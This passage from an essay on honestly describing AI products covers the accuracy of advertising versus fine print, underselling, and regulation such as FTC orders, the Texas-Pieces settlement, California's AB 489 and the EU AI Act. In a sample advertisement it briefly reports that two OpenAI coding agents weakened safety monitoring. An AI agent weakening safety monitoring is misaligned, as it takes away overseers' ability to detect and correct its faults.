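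Developers may not want to mention that people need to check a system's work, because checking reduces the time savings they can advertise. If an agent saves an engineer two hours but the engineer spends 90 minutes reviewing its work, the net saving is half an hour.

The description should also state which organization is responsible for errors and what it will do about them. A company that invites people to trust its system's answers takes on some responsibility for them, whether or not a court would agree. Saying so could make the company easier to sue, which is probably why lawyers prefer to leave it vague. But a customer who knows that the seller will pay for mistakes can reasonably check the answers less than one who would bear the whole loss.

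### Making every channel agree

An honest description does little good if the product's name or advertising contradicts it. Galactica's model card warned that the model often hallucinated, but its website advertised the model as a new way to access what we know about the universe. Someone who saw only the website had no reason to look for the card.

A company could test for such contradictions before launch. It could show four groups of people one item each (the name, the advertisement, the interface or the small print) and ask how many errors they expect in 100 attempts at a particular task. If people who saw the advertisement expect two and people who read the small print expect 20, the advertisement, the small print or both are misleading. The test would cost little compared with a product launch, but acting on the result could be expensive because the company might have to give up a name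 it had spent months promoting.

### Two descriptions of the same agents

Suppose a company wanted to sell agents like OpenAI's and had only OpenAI's figures to go on. It could write a misleading advertisement in which every figure was correct:

> Meet your AI research engineer. It monitors training runs with a 79% success rate and takes on work that would take an expert up to eight hours. Its success rate on tasks of two to four hours has doubled since March. AI can make mistakes.

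Readers would probably assume that an engineer who can do all this can also write serving code. They would not learn that "doubled" means a rise from 23% to 46%, or that without help the agents completed only 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks.

An honest version might read:

> These coding agents do some AI research tasks well and others badly. At OpenAI, from August to mid-October 2026, they completed without human help an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code. OpenAI based these estimates on tasks its staff chose to hand over, so your results may differ. The agents can miss faults. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring. We recommend keeping someone on call during training runs and having an engineer review all serving code. We will pay to repair damage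 that our agents cause, up to the limit in your contract.

The last two sentences are invented because they state a seller's decisions, not OpenAI's measurements. This version is more than twice as long and will put off customers who mainly want serving code. But it gives a team that needs help with monitoring a better reason to buy than the title "AI research engineer" does.

### Underselling

Khadpe's participants were more willing to keep using a travel bot when it was described as a toddler, so a company might be tempted to describe a good system as a poor one. The company would get better ratings, and nobody would complain of broken promises.

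But underselling also misinforms people, and they may act on it. In the example above, a team that dismisses a good monitoring agent as a toy loses about an hour on every task it could have delegated. If the system is good at spotting dangerous drug combinations, ignoring it could do much more harm than that. Underselling can also be a way to avoid responsibility. If a company calls its system a toy but expects people to use it for serious work, it can blame them for relying on it when something goes wrong.

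Khadpe and colleagues suggested switching from a competent-sounding description to a humbler one. This might work commercially, but the two descriptions can't both be accurate, and people would get the accurate one too late or not at all.

A developer can tell people not to use a system to work out doses even if it usually gets them right, because the errors could be fatal, but saying that the system can't work out doses would be false. Engineers similarly set the weight limit on a bridge well below the load that would break it, which isn't lying because the limit is an instruction about how to use the bridge. The developer can give the success rate and the stricter rule together, and explain why the rule is stricter.

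Sometimes the developer doesn't know how good a system is. If a small test suggests a success rate somewhere between 60% and 90%, the honest description gives that range rather than the lower figure alone. Gaertig and Simmons found that people don't mind advice in the form of a range.

A description that was accurate when written can also come to understate a system's abilities. OpenAI's estimate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. If even part of that rise reflects better agents, a customer who relied on the March figure in October would have expected too little. The description should therefore give a date and system version for every success rate, and the developer has to pay for new tests after each major change.

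### Will anyone read it?

Few people will read a long description of a system's abilities. Even the permanent one- or two-line notices under chatbots seem to achieve little, so a page of success rates may do no better. A long description can also make things worse if the company later uses it to argue that it warned customers.

The objection is probably right for most individual users, who need the relevant part of the description when they choose a task. When an engineer asks an agent to write serving code, the interface could show only "about 25% of these tasks succeed without help". Unlike a fixed notice, this line would change with the task. Whether people would still read it after the hundredth task is unknown but would be easy to test.

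Detailed descriptions also have other readers. A hospital's purchasing department may study one before buying software that thousands of patients will never know about. Journalists and rival companies can check a figure such as 98% and show that it is wrong, which they can't do with a word like "trusted". Workado's customers benefited from someone testing the detector, even if they hadn't read the fine print.

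Writing the description also forces the developer to find out how good the system is. A company that has to state a success rate for legal letters must first test the system on them. This testing is useful even if customers never read the description, but the requirement only works if someone can punish a company for making up the figure.

### What US regulators have demanded

The FTC took action against DoNotPay, which sold a subscription service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and advertised as able to write "ironclad" demand letters and contracts, according to the Federal Register's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer, and that it hired no attorneys to check the quality of its legal features. The agency also alleged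 that DoNotPay falsely claimed it could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the owner's email address.

The settlement required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The company may no longer claim that a product performs a professional service like a human unless it has evidence that meets the standards generally accepted in the relevant field. For a legal service, that presumably means lawyers have reviewed the output.

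The order doesn't require DoNotPay to publish that evidence. In letters sent in January 2025, the FTC (2025) rejected two groups' requests for stricter terms. One group wanted clear disclaimers about errors and a detailed explanation of how the AI worked, and the other wanted audits before release and throughout the product's life. The agency replied that a broad ban on misleading and unsupported claims was enough. Leaving out the disclaimers probably did customers little harm, since standing notices perform poorly. The lack of audits matters more, because customers have to rely on the FTC to notice when a claim is unsupported.

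The FTC's order against Workado is similar. The company must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its AI detectors work, keep that evidence, and email its customers about the settlement. It must also report to the FTC one year after the order and then annually for three more years. The commissioners approved the order 3–0. Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims was still developing, but would probably involve information about how a company had trained and tested its model. Neither order binds other companies, but both show what the FTC may object to.

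Texas went further in its 2024 settlement with Pieces. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's hallucination rates were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, said its figures were correct and paid no penalty. Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements* sets out the terms Pieces agreed to, which cover much of what an honest description needs. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must either define the metric and explain how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to back up the claim. It must also tell customers about the data or models it used in training, the product's intended use, its known limitations and the kinds of misuse that make errors more likely. It must give customers enough information to monitor the output for inaccuracies.

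These terms run through 2029, with periodic checks by the state (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). They have two main gaps. Pieces can avoid explaining a success rate by not advertising one, and the documents go to its customers, mostly hospitals, rather than to the patients the summaries describe.

### California's law on health titles

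California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, regulates what an AI system may be called rather than how its accuracy is reported. It extends existing rules on health professionals' titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. State law already stopped unlicensed people from using words or letters that imply they hold a health care license. Companies now may not use those terms in an AI system's advertising or functionality, or suggest that a licensed human is giving the advice when an AI is. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the boards that license health professionals can go to court to stop it.

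The law covers both advertising and functionality, so a company can't avoid it by putting a modest name on the website and having the chatbot introduce itself as a doctor. This helps make companies describe a chatbot consistently across channels. But the law doesn't regulate accuracy, so an excellent chatbot would probably break it if called "Dr. Finch", while a terrible one called "Health Helper" would not. Phrases such as "medical expert" are harder to classify because they suggest knowledge without clearly claiming a license. The law applies only to health care, so it doesn't affect a "robot lawyer".

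In 2026, California's legislature passed SB 903, which would have banned offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, including by claiming that a chatbot "is a therapist or provides therapy". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed AB 1979 (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). AB 1979 stops health care providers from letting AI independently perform clinical work that requires a license.

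Another of that year's bills, AB 2575, dealt with responsibility for errors. It would protect health workers' freedom to override an AI system that supports clinical decisions. It would also stop companies that develop or deploy such a system from using a worker's ability to override it as a legal defense. As of mid-September, when *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) described the bill, the governor had not decided whether to sign it.

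### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a full description, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and developers must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover the system's intended purpose, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or lead to harm, and the human oversight it needs.

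The EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy, and it leaves much of the detail on how to measure accuracy to technical standards. The instructions it requires are for the organizations that use the system, so a job applicant rejected by one of those organizations may never see them. Most general chatbots are not high-risk in themselves, so these duties don't automatically apply to a company that calls its chatbot an expert, though EU consumer law still prohibits misleading advertising. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for many systems.

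The table compares how far each set of rules covers the items in an honest description.

| | FTC orders | Texas and Pieces | California's AB 489 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Not required | Intended use | Not required | Intended purpose |
| Success rate and method | Evidence for any claim, but no duty to publish it | Definition and method for advertised metrics, or an audit | Not required | Accuracy and metrics |
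| Errors | Not required | Known limitations and risks | Not required | Foreseeable risks |
| Who checks | Not required | Information for monitoring errors | Not required | Human oversight measures |
| Who answers for failure | Not required | Not required | Not required | Developer's name and contact details |
| Agreement between channels | No misleading claims | No misleading claims | Titles in advertising and functionality | Not covered by these articles |

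The two FTC orders require evidence for a claim but don't require the company to make one, so publishing a success rate can be riskier than just calling a product "smart". The Texas settlement has the same problem with advertised metrics, although it requires Pieces to disclose limitations whether or not it advertises any. Requiring companies to report a success rate for each task would remove the advantage of staying vague, as the EU's rules partly do for high-risk systems.

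None of the American cases involved underselling. A ban on misleading performance claims could in principle cover a description that makes a system sound worse than it is. But customers who skip a useful product because of its modest description are unlikely to find out what they missed, so regulators will hear few complaints.
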